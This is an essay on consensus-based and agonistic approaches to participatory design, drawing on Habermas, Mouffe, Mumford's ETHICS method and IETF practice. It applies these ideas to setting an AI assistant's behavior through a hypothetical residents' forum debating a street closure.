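# Consensus versus agonism in participatory design

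## Participatory design and the problem of disagreement

Participatory design is the practice of designing a technology, such as factory software, a public website or an AI system, together with the people who will use it or be affected by it. Participants help decide what the technology should do, often by working with designers on mock-ups and prototypes. Simonsen and Robertson (2013), in *Routledge International Handbook of Participatory Design*, describe the field as the "direct involvement of people in the co-design of the technologies they use". Smith, Loi and colleagues' *Routledge International Handbook of Contemporary Participatory Design* (2025) extends the work to environments, organizations and institutions, and includes AI among the field's current concerns.

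In *Scandinavian Design*, Pelle Ehn gives a technical and a political reason for involving people in design. Skilled users know things that designers don't, so their participation tends to produce better products. Participation also raises questions of power and control, since people arguably ought to have a say in decisions about their own lives. The meaning of a disagreement depends on which reason one has in mind. If the aim is a better product, a disagreement between participants is useful information, and the designer should find out what each of them has noticed. But if the aim is to share power, they may be disagreeing about who gets to decide, which more facts won't settle.

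Designers have responded to disagreement in two broad ways. Some work toward a result that every stakeholder (a person or group with an interest in how the system turns out) can accept. Others draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe and try to keep disagreement visible and open, because they suspect that apparent agreement often leaves somebody out.

Participatory design began in open conflict. In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with Norway's Iron and Metalworkers Union to give its members more influence over the computer systems entering their workplaces, as Kuhn and Winograd recount in *Participatory Design* (1996). *Participatory Design that Matters* (Bødker and Kyng, 2018) reports that at one factory, the project showed that a new production planning system would inevitably lead to more overtime, and that its shop-floor terminals let workers enter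 data but gave them no status information in return. Ehn and other researchers on the early projects deliberately sided with the workers. They rejected what they called the harmony view, on which conflicts in an organization come from misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up. Still, everyone knew who the parties were, and union and management each had representatives who could negotiate and sign agreements. That changed as the unions weakened and designers took their methods elsewhere. Björgvinsson, Ehn and Hillgren (2010), in *Participatory design and "democratizing innovation"*, describe a field that had moved into public spaces and everyday life. In Malmö, they helped an association of immigrant women explore services such as cooking lunches at local companies and meals for refugee teenagers. The interested parties came to include a care company, the city authorities, the women's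 husbands and possibly the trade unions, which might see unfair competition with regular jobs. The project had no list of these parties at the start and no representative who could sign an agreement for all of them.

Bødker and Kyng suspect that most researchers in the field would still agree that design is political and can involve deep conflict. They add that in many projects this idea doesn't affect what anyone does, and that people often avoid conflict because they want to do good. Whether that is a failing depends partly on what sort of agreement a project is meant to reach.

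### What people can agree on

Consensus is agreement among all parties. People use the word for agreement on reasons, an outcome or a procedure, and a group can easily have one of these without the others.

If workers and managers had both concluded that the screens of the Norwegian terminals should show status information because the person running a machine ought to control it, they would have agreed on reasons, which is the most demanding kind of agreement. If the workers wanted the information for the sake of control and the managers wanted it to shorten stoppages, they would agree only on the outcome. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that law depends heavily on agreement of this sort. Participants in a legal controversy settle on a result and on fairly narrow explanations for it, and when they disagree about an abstraction they move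 to something more particular. Sunstein sees this as a source of social stability and a way for diverse people to show one another respect. But if the new screens turned out to slow production, the managers would lose their reason for supporting them, and the workers could not appeal to any principle that both sides had accepted.

Agreement on a procedure means that the parties accept a way of deciding and will live with results they dislike. The details of the procedure matter a great deal, as Sweden's Joint Regulation Act of 1977 illustrates, although its procedure was set by law and did not depend on the parties' agreement. According to Ehn, the act required employers to negotiate with the local union before making major changes in production. Unions could open negotiations on any production issue and see the documents that management referred to. But when the two sides failed to agree,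 the employer decided alone. The prime minister, Olof Palme, had called the act Sweden's greatest reform since universal suffrage, but many union members felt let down by what followed.

A majority vote requires less agreement on an outcome than consensus does, since the losers need not find the result tolerable, let alone right. They may have agreed beforehand to be bound by the vote, but that is agreement on a procedure. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has tried hard to keep voting and consensus separate. Its working groups sometimes hum for or against a proposal so that nobody mistakes the exercise for a ballot. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) explains that a group has consensus when everyone is satisfied enough to have no specific objection left, even if some would have preferred another design.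 Resnick therefore advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with option A, and why, since asking whether everyone is happy with it draws needless complaints.

If an objector remains unsatisfied, the chair may still declare "rough consensus", provided that the group has genuinely considered the objection and can explain why it will not change course. The objector can appeal. Rough consensus depends on whether the group has answered the objections, much more than on the head count. A hundred people in favor and five against may therefore fall short of it, while five in favor and a hundred against may still be enough.

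*Introduction: Meeting in the Middle* (2013), the opening article of an interdisciplinary volume on compromise, distinguishes compromise from both consensus and dissensus by three features: each side makes concessions, nobody coerces them, and the controversy continues, with each side still thinking it was right.

Resnick accepts compromises between engineering goals, such as trading processor speed for lower power consumption, but opposes some compromises between people. One is capitulation, where a tired minority stops arguing although nobody has answered its objection. Another is horse-trading, where two camps drop their objections to each other's proposals and put both into the standard. By the definition in *Introduction: Meeting in the Middle*, that trade looks like a good compromise. The different settings probably explain the disagreement. An unanswered technical objection may leave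 a defect in the protocol even after the objectors give up, whereas two groups that split a budget may have no error to correct. Participatory design involves both kinds of dispute, often in one meeting. It also tends to lack a chair who can check objections against technical requirements the group already shares, which the IETF method relies on.

### Three pictures of democracy

Behind these distinctions stand different ideas of what democracy is for.

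The aggregative view treats democracy as a fair way of adding up the preferences people already have, usually by voting. On this view, a losing minority has no grounds to complain about the procedure as long as its votes counted equally.

In the deliberative view, whose best-known theorist is Jürgen Habermas, decisions are legitimate when they result from free and equal public reasoning. Participants owe one another reasons and may change their minds after hearing those of others.

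Designers take their account of agonism mainly from Mouffe. In this account, conflict between legitimate opponents is a permanent and valuable part of democratic life, and institutions should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them.

Actual positions are less neatly divided than this. In *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy*, Mansbridge, Bohman and colleagues (2010) accept self-interest in deliberation as long as fairness constrains it. They count fully cooperative negotiation as deliberation and think that deliberation and voting can complement each other. So a designer can favor deliberation without expecting participants to be selfless or to reach unanimity. Agonism is also not entirely new to participatory design. Björgvinsson and colleagues consider it very much in line with the early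 union projects, which tried negotiation models for making hostile struggles within companies more constructive.

### How an AI system's behavior is set

A typical AI assistant is a language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. That training alone would not give it a settled way of answering contested questions. People give it one through behavior settings, which are choices that determine what the system does by default.

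Some of these are written principles. A developer writes a document on how the model should behave (Anthropic calls its own a constitution, OpenAI a Model Spec), then trains the model on examples that follow it or has another model grade answers against it. A principle such as "be even-handed on political questions" leaves a lot to the interpretation of whoever writes the examples or grades the answers.

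To collect human preference data, developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask them to pick the better one. They fit a reward model to these choices, which gives each answer a numerical score, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. In the standard form, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. Suppose 70 raters out of 100 prefer A. The best fit puts A's score about 0.85 above B's, and training pushes the assistant toward answers like A for all its users, including people who think like the other 30. The fit would be the same if all 100 raters had been unsure and had each leaned 70 to 30 toward A, so the scores for this comparison can't be used to tell whether raters disagreed with each other or were individually unsure.

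System instructions come later, when the organization that deploys an assistant, such as a bank or a city council, writes a text that the model receives before each conversation. The text sets out what role the model should play and what it should avoid, and users usually don't see it. Thresholds are simpler. A program that screens comments for abuse might score each one between 0 and 1, and the operator picks the score above which a comment is removed. A lower threshold removes more abuse but also more harmless remarks, often from people other than those the abuse was hurting.

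At each of these points someone has to decide how to handle disagreement, and the usual practice is to eliminate it. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) call the result perspectival homogenization, which occurs when a step in development unjustifiably excludes or weakens a relevant difference of view. When several people label the same comment as hateful or harmless and the developer keeps only the majority label, the minority's judgment is lost from the data. When the developer averages numerical ratings, the minority's judgment still counts but has less influence. Fazelpour and Fleisher point to systems that disproportionately mislabel posts in African American English as toxic and others that fail to recognize homophobic content as hate speech, cases in which the minority may have been the people who best understood what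 the words meant.

Their argument is mainly about knowledge. They maintain that dissent can carry information the majority lacks, even on questions with a correct answer, and that some dissent is irrelevant to the task. This is a good reason to record disagreement while building a system, but a committed deliberative democrat could accept the whole argument, because it doesn't settle whether the people concerned should try to agree in the end.

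Giving each person a separate assistant with separate settings avoids the problem up to a point in private conversations. One person's settings can still affect other people, as when an assistant helps one neighbor draft a complaint about another. Developers also commonly train one model for a very large number of users, and many uses have a shared product, such as a summary that everyone reads or a discussion thread that can have only one cut-off for removing comments.

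### The street and the forum's assistant

In a hypothetical case, a residents' forum has 100 voters and an AI assistant that answers questions about local affairs and summarizes the forum's discussions. The city has proposed closing one street to cars. Sixty voters are residents who favor the plan because they want less noise and a street that children can cross. Thirty are shopkeepers, who are divided because some expect more customers on foot and others worry about deliveries and customers who come by car. The remaining ten are disabled drivers who oppose the plan because several of them can reach the street's pharmacy only by parking outside it.

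The city will decide whether to close the street, but the forum is choosing how the assistant should discuss the plan, which is also contentious. When a newcomer asks "Is the closure a good idea?", the assistant's answer may influence what people later tell the city. Many residents would like the assistant to report, accurately, that most of the forum supports the plan. The drivers reply that opening with the majority's view makes their objection seem minor. Some shopkeepers would be content with a summary of whatever all three groups accept, but the drivers fear it would mention quieter evenings and leave out the pharmacy.

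Everyone in the forum says the assistant should be balanced. For some residents that means giving each group space in proportion to its size, and for the drivers it means giving each group a full hearing. The forum could write either interpretation into a principle or a system instruction. It could also ask members to rate sample answers, or set a threshold for how much support a statement needs before it enters the summary.

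The three groups could plausibly reach limited agreement. They might all accept a rule that the assistant always mentions access for disabled people, the residents out of fairness and the shopkeepers because some disabled drivers are their customers. They might also agree to reopen the wording after six months, whoever wins now. The drivers have more at stake in the street than anyone else in the forum, but they could still lose any straight vote on what the assistant says.

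## The case for designing toward agreement

In a straight vote, the forum's residents could decide what the assistant says about the street without explaining to the disabled drivers why quieter evenings matter more than reaching the pharmacy. Defenders of consensus object that this would bind the drivers to a decision without giving them a reason they could accept.

### What makes a discussion fair

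Habermas separates rational consensus from mere agreement. People may agree because somebody has threatened or misled them, or because they want the meeting to end, and he doesn't think such agreement makes a decision legitimate. His conditions for rational consensus therefore concern the discussion that produces it. Mouffe (2000) presents the political theorist Seyla Benhabib's restatement of these conditions in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*. Everyone has the same chance to speak, ask questions and open a debate. Everyone may also question the topics on the agenda, the rules of the discussion and the way people apply them. Nobody can settle in advance who takes part, since an excluded group can claim a place by showing that the proposed rule affects it.

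A chair who gave each member of the forum three minutes to speak would partly meet the first condition but neither of the other two. Under the second, the drivers could ask why the forum is discussing the wording of a summary before deciding whether the assistant should comment on the closure at all. Under the third, they could object to a rule that allots space by head count.

The information systems researchers Klein and Hirschheim (1996) work from an earlier, still more demanding list of Habermas's conditions. Participants must be equally able to express their feelings and intentions, a condition meant to guard against insincerity. They must also be equally able to give and refuse orders, and to call one another to account. Few workplaces come close to meeting that last condition. A clerk who takes orders from a manager all week may not make much use of an equal right to speak in a design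 workshop.

Habermas and his followers know that no real meeting satisfies all this. They treat the ideal as a regulative idea, a standard that people can approach and use to criticize what they have, without expecting to reach it. They think the obstacles are practical, such as people's inability to set their own interests aside completely. (Mouffe thinks the obstacle is more fundamental, because every consensus excludes someone.) Klein and Hirschheim would be content with removing the worst inequities and achieving about as much fairness as a well-functioning parliament. If the discussion still didn't lead to agreement, they would hold a fair vote.

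They also borrow an argument from the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. Anyone who sincerely argues that fair discussion is impossible has already agreed to listen to counterarguments and not to use force, and so relies on what they deny. The argument is clever, but it proves less than a designer needs. It may show what people commit themselves to once they start arguing in good faith, but not that they will end up agreeing. It also gives a manager who can get the same result by issuing an instruction no reason to start arguing.

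John Rawls, the other main source of deliberative theory, restricts the kind of reasons people may offer, whereas Habermas puts no limit on what they may bring up. When citizens decide constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, Rawls thinks they should argue from considerations that others can reasonably accept as free and equal citizens, whatever their religion or moral outlook. He calls this public reason. Mouffe explains that its framework includes principles of justice that people would choose in an "original position", an imagined situation in which they set aside their particular characteristics and interests. A shopkeeper following Rawls could argue that the assistant should mention the effect on people's livelihoods, but couldn't argue that a favorable summary would be good for his own shop. This example stretches the idea, since Rawls meant it for the basic terms of political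 life, not the wording of a local summary.

### Enid Mumford and the ETHICS method

British companies began to use agreement as a design method in their offices in the 1970s, largely through Enid Mumford. She had studied dockworkers and coal miners before turning to computers. She belonged to the socio-technical school, which held that a firm should design its technology and its organization of work together, so that improving one doesn't harm the other.

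*A Lifetime of Theory and Action on the Ethical Use of Computers* (Porra and Hirschheim, 2007) describes the project that taught Mumford the most. Turners Asbestos Cement wanted to put its sales office on computer terminals. Mumford surveyed the clerks about their jobs, discussed the results with them in small groups and suggested that they think about solutions, then forgot that she had suggested it. When the technical designers presented their own plan to the assembled clerks, they expected applause, but the clerks were silent. A senior clerk then thanked them and presented a plan that the clerks had drawn up in the meantime. It dealt with most of the office's problems, and the firm adopted it.

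Mumford turned the lesson into a method called ETHICS (Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems). Leitch and Warren (2010) list the steps of an early version in *ETHICS*. Staff fill in questionnaires about what they need from their work, and a committee of users, managers and technical staff turns the answers into objectives. The committee then draws up social and technical solutions separately, combines them, ranks the combinations, plans the best ones in detail and picks one.

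The amount of agreement needed depends on the level of the organization. Hawgood, Land and Mumford, in *A Participative Approach to Forward Planning and System Change*, distinguish three forms of participation. They recommend consultative participation for strategic planning, in which senior managers decide after consulting the groups below them. Representative participation suits defining a system that covers several departments, with a design team that includes selected or elected representatives of every grade of staff and every union. Consensus participation is for the detailed design of work within one department. All the staff help diagnose the department's problems and discuss the design team's alternatives at staff meetings. Hawgood and colleagues admit that consensus "does not always emerge easily" and that the department may have to resolve conflicts of interest first.

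Staff come closest to deciding by consensus at the bottom of the organization, on questions that others have already narrowed. A steering group, generally made up of managers, union officials and representatives of other major interests, sets the new system's objectives and constraints. A department could agree completely on how to handle invoices without ever having discussed whether it wanted a computer. The union officials in the steering group could raise that question, but this arrangement falls well short of giving staff an equal right to question the agenda.

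At Rolls Royce, the department that processed purchase invoices had an aging, demoralized staff, and young employees refused to work there. A design group with members from each section, chaired by a senior clerk, drew up three ways of reorganizing the work. After a meeting of all the clerks, chaired by a union official, the department chose teams in which each clerk would learn every task for a particular set of suppliers. Some clerks thought this too demanding and asked to stay on routine work, so the firm set up a service center for them, in the hope that it would be temporary. It isn't clear that they ever came to agree with the plan. Porra and Hirschheim report that morale recovered and that other departments began to take an interest in the staff.

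Mumford took her idea of what agreement should look like from Mary Parker Follett, an American social worker who wrote about management in the 1920s. Follett thought people could handle a difference in three ways. One side can dominate, both can compromise and get less than they wanted, or they can find a new arrangement that gives both what they want, which she called integration. In *Designing for Freedom in a Technical World*, Mumford (1996) asks design groups to aim for integration. They begin by agreeing on what the problems are. Everyone has equal status in meetings, so a junior clerk's views carry as much weight as a senior manager's, and technical specialists may not push their favorite solutions. Mumford calls the approach utopian and compares it to Habermas's ideal speech situation.

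Mumford's account of Follett includes the claim that people can solve any conflict if they understand it and want a solution. This closely resembles the harmony view that Ehn and others had rejected in Scandinavia. Mumford was probably less optimistic in practice. She had written with Hawgood and Land that technical specialists and users may have major conflicts of interest, and that a group without an active role in the design tends to get a system that doesn't meet its needs.

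Researchers in information systems later made the connection to Habermas explicit. Hirschheim and Klein (1994), in *Realizing Emancipatory Principles in Information Systems Development*, used ETHICS as a case study in building his ideas into a development method. Two years later they discussed what a system is for, using the term "design ideal" for the good a system should achieve, which might be profit or control by the local workforce. Any choice of ideal favors some people over others, so they consider the neutral systems analyst a myth and want the people concerned to settle the choice by argument.

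### Consensus as a community's own custom

In these British and American cases, a researcher brought the ideal of consensus into a hierarchy. For *Community Consensus* (2012), Winschiers-Theophilus, Bidwell and colleagues worked in places where people already held that ideal. Many rural African communities make decisions in long meetings that French-speaking Africans call palaver. Participants share experiences, go over the history of the clan, consider the interests of the dead as well as the living, and continue until they agree. The researchers connect this with Ubuntu, the idea that a person is a person through other people. On this view, a designer works with a group that already exists and has its own ways of deciding, rather than forming one from separate individuals.

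The project began in 2008 and involved about twenty members of Herero communities at two sites in eastern Namibia, together with eight designers. They wanted to build a system for preserving local knowledge passed on by word of mouth. An earlier study in Namibia had found that standard participatory methods such as brainstorming clashed with local habits, partly because junior people don't volunteer opinions in front of their elders. So the designers followed village protocol. They told an elder about each planned session before anyone else. One of the designers came from the village and translated, but as a young man he was expected to listen and not to initiate anything.

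The villagers regularly led the sessions away from the designers' schedule and aims, an experience Winschiers-Theophilus and colleagues call "being participated". They found it uncomfortable at first but came to see it as evidence that the community was in control. They acknowledge that slow results frustrated both sides, and that the designers' reluctance to put forward their own ideas confused villagers who expected a finished system. The researchers remained unsure whether the villagers saw themselves as the system's owners or designers.

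The study makes it hard to dismiss consensus as a Western philosopher's fantasy. It also shows that people can recognize a consensus custom as their own even when it violates Habermas's conditions. Winschiers-Theophilus and colleagues point out that designers who insist that junior members speak up are imposing their own idea of democracy on the community, while designers who don't insist may never hear from those members. The study offers limited evidence about disagreement because it doesn't follow any particular dispute among the villagers from beginning to end.

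### One artifact, and whether people stand by it

The most practical argument for agreement is that designers eventually have to build something. A forum page, for example, can have only one summary at the top, so its designers have to decide whether that summary opens with the majority's support.

This shows that somebody must decide, but a vote or an order from the forum's owner would also produce a single summary. Agreement matters more when people share one artifact, because those who lose a decision can't switch to another and so have a stronger claim to terms they can live with. Through discussion, people may also find a design that nobody had proposed at the outset. Sometimes they learn that they need to share less than they assumed, as with the service center at Rolls Royce.

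A second argument is that people stand by what they have accepted. Hawgood and colleagues hypothesize that employees will be committed to running a system efficiently if they designed it. The early projects fit this hypothesis, but neither Turners nor Rolls Royce had a comparison department where managers imposed an equally good design. The clerks may have worked better because they had consented, or because their new jobs were more interesting.

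The Digital Equipment Corporation provides a harder test. Its salespeople often listed the wrong parts when ordering computers for customers, and these mistakes cost millions of dollars a year. In the 1980s, Digital spent about three years developing a program called XSEL to help prevent them. Salespeople sat in the design group and tested each version, and the group emailed the sales offices to report progress and ask for their views on difficult decisions. The offices welcomed the finished program. Then, according to Porra and Hirschheim, the salespeople gradually stopped using it and the errors increased again. XSEL added a step to their work, and they could make a rough list in their heads faster than the program could process its 15,000 rules. In Mumford's own, more favorable account, XSEL worked fairly successfully for a number of years, which could also be true. The salespeople had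 agreed to a forecast of how useful the program would be, and having participated in the design didn't make them keep using it once that forecast turned out wrong.

Mumford's *Socio-Technical Design* gives another, larger example. In the early 1970s, Italian unions won agreements with companies such as Fiat and Olivetti on more flexible ways of organizing production. After an economic crisis in 1974, managers began restoring the old system in order to break the unions. A follower of Habermas can answer that the companies had agreed out of fear of the unions, so there had never been a rational consensus, only a bargain that lasted until the balance of power changed. That is a reasonable description of what happened in Italy, but if every agreement that collapses is judged not to have been a real one, no evidence could count against the claim that real agreements last. A safer claim is that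 people tend to keep an agreement while their reasons for accepting it still hold. This supports finding out what those reasons are and meeting again when they change.

### Who gains from a veto

Consensus appeals to the drivers because it gives them a veto. The residents don't need to negotiate under majority rule, but if every group has to accept the wording, they must offer the drivers something.

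How much they must offer depends on the default outcome, *d*, which is what happens if the talks fail. A group that can block a proposal will accept *x* only if it likes *x* at least as much as *d*. Requiring agreement therefore protects each group from anything worse than *d* but doesn't guarantee anything better. Suppose the assistant stays silent about the closure until the groups agree on a text. The residents want it to report their majority, so the drivers can hold out for a sentence about the pharmacy. Now suppose the assistant already opens with the majority's support and will keep doing so until everyone accepts a change. The drivers still have a veto, but it gives them no leverage, and the same rule now protects the stronger side, because the residents can block every improvement the drivers suggest.

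Labor law provides real examples of how the value of a veto depends on what happens without agreement. In West Germany in the 1970s, Mumford reports, an employer needed the agreement of the works council, an elected body of employees, to reorganize work. Without it, the existing arrangement stayed in place, so the veto was useful against employers who wanted change. The veto alone would have done little for workers who wanted to change jobs that were already monotonous, and reformers also relied on new legislation and subsidies. Under Sweden's Joint Regulation Act, the employer got what it wanted if the two sides didn't agree, so the union had no effective veto.

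Adding parties makes the problem worse. If each group has a 0.9 probability of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, then three groups will all accept it about 73 percent of the time, and ten groups about 35 percent. Real negotiators revise their proposals, so these figures are too low, but every extra veto makes change harder. Klein and Hirschheim remark that "inaction favors the status quo, which could be worse than change." They were warning analysts who avoid value choices for fear of abuse, but the warning applies equally to a group that can't act until everyone is satisfied. Delay rarely harms all parties equally. A resident waiting for a better summary can tolerate another year of delay more easily than a driver who can't get to the pharmacy.

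A veto is also of little use to people who are afraid to use it. A junior clerk with a formal right to block the manager's plan may well keep quiet. The criticisms of ETHICS that Leitch and Warren list include that the presence of managers inhibits workers, and that solutions everybody accepts are unlikely to be radical.

A designer who wants agreement to protect weaker groups has to consider what happens if the talks fail. If the current arrangement already harms one group, the forum could make it expire on a fixed date, so that the people who benefit from it also have something to lose without an agreement.

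### Making the powerful give reasons

The remaining argument, the one closest to Habermas, is that people who have to justify a decision to those it affects can't rely on rank alone and must make claims that others can check.

Klein and Hirschheim consider the objection that participatory design is too expensive because it would cut profits, bankrupt firms and put people out of work. If a chief executive said this, it might end the conversation. But treated as an argument, it depends on the factual claim that participation can't survive in a market economy, which examples of participatory firms that stay in business would refute. If nobody can find any, the other side can still argue that democracy matters more than profit and that competition would stay fair if a law bound all companies, as Norway roughly did and Germany did to some extent. The parties may then have to argue about whether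 democracy does matter more than profit. Even if they never agree, the discussion has been useful because it has replaced a vague objection with a fairly precise one.

The main weakness of this case is that people with power may not have to listen. At Digital, managers involved the sales force because they believed it would otherwise refuse to use the program. The clerks at Turners had a good plan, but the firm was free to ignore it. Good arguments did not persuade managers to act against their own interests in any of the four projects that Porra and Hirschheim describe. Arguments seem to have helped most where the weaker side also had something the stronger side needed, or where both stood to gain.

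Discussion can itself put pressure on people who disagree. Klein and Hirschheim acknowledge that social norms discourage dissent and that people tire of arguing. As remedies, they cite the sociologist Harold Wilensky's advice to avoid "agreement by exhaustion" and set up formal adversary procedures, and they suggest software that lets people contribute anonymously and an ombudsman to watch for abuses of power. Adversary procedures are a striking choice for defenders of rational consensus, because they resemble a courtroom, where two sides are expected to keep disagreeing until someone else decides.

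People may also differ over what counts as a reason. Winschiers-Theophilus and colleagues mention an earlier project in which farmers in southern Africa evaluated a program that gave advice based on ecological models. The program could display the logic behind each recommendation, but the farmers weren't interested in that. They wanted to hear about people they knew who had followed the advice. That is a sensible way to judge advice for someone who knows their neighbors well but doesn't know the model. In a meeting where only explicit arguments count, though, people who reason this way could easily seem to have no argument.

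## Mouffe's argument that every consensus excludes someone

A deliberative democrat would probably blame the farmers' trouble on a badly designed discussion, and would change the rules so that a neighbor's experience counted as a reason. Mouffe would expect the new rules to put somebody else at a disadvantage. In her 2000 paper, she argues that no discussion, however well designed, can produce an agreement that leaves nobody out.

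Mouffe agrees with deliberative democrats that the aggregative view, which treats democracy as adding up preferences, is too thin, and she shares their worry about citizens who no longer trust parties and institutions. But she objects that both camps imagine individuals who reason, either about their own interests or about what is fair to everyone, and who seem to have no group loyalties or place in a structure of power.

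Her argument has four steps:

1. People hold values that conflict, and some of these conflicts have no rational resolution.
2. A fair procedure can't get around this, because every procedure already carries commitments about what matters.
3. Participants can't leave power outside the discussion either. It helps make them who they are, as well as affecting what they dare to say.
4. Any consensus is therefore a temporary hegemony, an arrangement of power that has come to look natural or neutral, and it leaves someone out.

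### Where reasons and procedures run out

Rawls and Habermas both accept that free people will go on disagreeing about religion and how to live, but each tries to mark off an area where people can still agree. For Rawls, this area is the principles of justice that govern public institutions. Habermas separates questions about the good life, whose answers vary between communities, from questions of justice, which he thinks people can answer impartially. Mouffe thinks each makes a successful objection to the other. Habermas says that Rawls's notion of a reasonable person depends on disputed philosophical views, and Rawls replies that Habermas can't design a procedure without taking some view of its results. Mouffe concludes that no area of politics is exempt from conflicts of value.

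Two failures don't prove that a third attempt would fail. Fossen (2008), in *Agonistic Critiques of Liberalism*, gives a version of the point that is probably stronger. Rawls already holds that people who reason well can reach different views of the good life, and agonists ask why such people should be any more likely to agree about justice. The question is fair, but it doesn't show that reasoning can't settle any dispute about justice.

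Mouffe's own example is the tension within liberal democracy between individual rights, which limit what a majority may do, and popular sovereignty, which means that the people rule. She thinks societies can balance the two in many ways, none of which is the rationally correct one. The forum has a small version of this problem. The residents can appeal to majority rule and the drivers to their right to be heard, and no formula determines how many sentences a majority of sixty deserves.

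In a later essay, *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe grants that not all conflicts are antagonistic. The properly political ones require a choice between alternatives that reason can't rank. If a parking bay outside the pharmacy would satisfy the drivers, the forum has a practical problem, and somebody should find that out before declaring the two sides irreconcilable. The 2000 paper offers no test for telling practical disputes from political ones.

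Deliberative democrats might hope to agree on a fair procedure and use it to settle disagreements about values. Mouffe answers with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that people can't communicate just by agreeing on definitions. They also have to mostly agree in the judgments they make with their words. The forum's members already agree that the assistant should be "balanced", but they apply the word in different ways. A more exact definition wouldn't solve this, because they would apply its words differently too.

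On this view, people can follow a rule because they share a practice they learned by taking part in it. Three-minute turns work well among people used to making a case to strangers. In the Namibian villages, where custom required young men to listen, equal turns would have replaced that custom with another practice. Mouffe concludes that there are no "purely neutral procedures".

Mouffe's argument seems right, but a procedure that isn't neutral may still be much fairer than another. Sweden's Joint Regulation Act and the IETF's rough consensus both suit some people better than others, though a weaker party would have good reason to prefer a procedure that obliges a group to answer objections.

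### How power makes groups

In the deliberative view, people come to a discussion with their identities and interests already formed, and they could reason together if power didn't interfere, as it does when a clerk is afraid of a manager. Mouffe thinks that power also shapes those identities and interests. In *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), she and the political theorist Ernesto Laclau argued that whatever a society accepts as simply the way things are began with acts of power, which shut out other possibilities.

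The forum's head count illustrates Mouffe's point, because it works only if somebody has put each member in exactly one group. A disabled shopkeeper who drives and lives on the street could belong to all three. If the forum invites comments "from residents" and "from businesses", the shopkeeper has to choose, and after a few months of arguing on one side may come to identify with it. A survey taken then would find a real difference of opinion between groups that the forum's categories had helped to create.

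Mouffe also takes from Jacques Derrida the idea that a group gets its identity by contrast with what it isn't, so every "we" needs a "they". She thinks this relation can always turn hostile, though it need not.

The force of Mouffe's argument depends on how far one takes the claim that power runs through everything, including reason. On the strong reading that Fossen considers, any appeal to reason is just an expression of power. Mouffe's own argument would then be just an expression of power too, and a deliberative democrat could dismiss it. On the weaker reading, reason is never entirely free of power, but people can still use it to criticize the powerful. Fossen finds that Mouffe sometimes appears to hold the strong view, and suggests that the weaker one may be enough to show that claims to have reason on one's side should stay open to challenge. Many deliberative democrats could accept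 that. Klein and Hirschheim, for example, built on Habermas and already thought the neutral systems analyst was a myth.

A practice becomes hegemonic when people stop noticing that it won out over alternatives. If the assistant opened every summary with the majority's view for five years, newcomers would assume that this is how summaries are written, and a driver who asked for something else would seem to want special treatment. Mouffe thinks it is impossible to get rid of power, so she asks which forms of it are most compatible with democratic values.

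### From enemies to adversaries

Mouffe uses "the political" for the antagonism that can arise in any human relationship, and "politics" for the practices and institutions that try to establish order despite it. Fossen illustrates the difference with the philosopher Brian Barry, who thought calls to politicize culture sounded like *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Barry saw Orwell's state as one where politics intruded into everything. An agonist would say that the state had abolished the political, or tried to, because it left people nowhere to contest anything.

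If people will always form a "we" against a "they", then democratic politics has to make the opposition between them less dangerous. Mouffe wants politics to turn antagonism, in which enemies try to destroy each other, into agonism between adversaries. She distinguishes adversaries from competitors, who may only want to win under the existing arrangement. Adversaries want to replace that arrangement, and she thinks no argument will reconcile their aims, although both sides accept the same procedures for pursuing the conflict.

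Adversaries share what Mouffe calls a conflictual consensus. They are loyal to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require. She lists liberal-conservative, social-democratic, neoliberal and radical-democratic interpretations, each with its own idea of the common good. *The Pluralism of Agonistic Pluralism* (Boomsma, 2018) explains this with Rawls's distinction between a shared concept and rival conceptions of it. People can change sides, but Mouffe compares this to a conversion, much as Thomas Kuhn described scientists adopting a new paradigm.

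Mouffe also thinks that arguments do little to make people loyal to democracy, and that people become democrats by taking part in democratic practices and identifying with a side. She therefore wants institutions to give an outlet to collective passions, the shared feelings that make people see themselves as a "we". Some deliberative democrats want this too. Boomsma reports that John Dryzek counts rhetoric, testimony and even gossip as deliberation, within certain limits.

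Mouffe predicts that where parties offer no real alternatives, citizens will become apathetic or turn to religious, ethnic and moral identities, whose conflicts democracy handles badly. She mentions the disaffection and far-right gains in Europe around 2000 as evidence. These fit the prediction but could have had many other causes, which she doesn't try to rule out in the paper.

Mouffe accepts compromise as a temporary respite in a continuing confrontation. If the forum's groups agreed to reopen the wording after six months, a deliberative democrat would hope they used the time to learn from each other and come closer to agreement. Mouffe would regard the six months as a truce and expect the drivers to spend them gathering support.

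### Who answers for a decision

Mouffe accepts that groups must decide, and that a decision ends the discussion, at least for the time being. But she demands that whoever decides admit to having excluded other possibilities, and never refuse responsibility "by invoking the commands of general rules or principles."

Suppose the forum's moderators allot space in the summary by head count, and the drivers complain. The moderators could reply that balance means proportional space. Mouffe would have them say that they chose to give numbers more weight than need, and that the drivers lost by it. The drivers would then know what to challenge and whom to hold to account. This is hard on volunteer moderators, who may prefer a rule that shields them from angry neighbors. It is also easy to admit an exclusion without acting on it. Moderators could say "we recognize that this excludes you" for years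 while the drivers still can't reach the pharmacy.

### The limits of agonism

Agonism also excludes some people. In the later essay, Mouffe says that the category of enemy remains for those who reject the conflictual consensus, and that they can't take part in the agonistic struggle. A forum member who thinks the closure is worth the harm to the drivers is the drivers' adversary. A member who says that disabled people shouldn't have a vote rejects equality, and the forum may refuse to include that view in the summary as one more opinion.

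So Mouffe's theory rests on a consensus that, by her own account, excludes someone. She says much the same. She rejects "total pluralism" and asks only that people acknowledge the limits on pluralism as political, rather than present them as requirements of morality or reason. Knops (2012) summarizes a defense of Mouffe by Gürsözlü, who argues that agonism is one more hegemonic project, within which Mouffe is entitled to speak of shared values. This makes her position consistent, but it also means she has no neutral argument for why an outsider should accept it. Boomsma, who mostly sides with her, concludes that accepting her basic distinctions is ultimately a matter of conviction.

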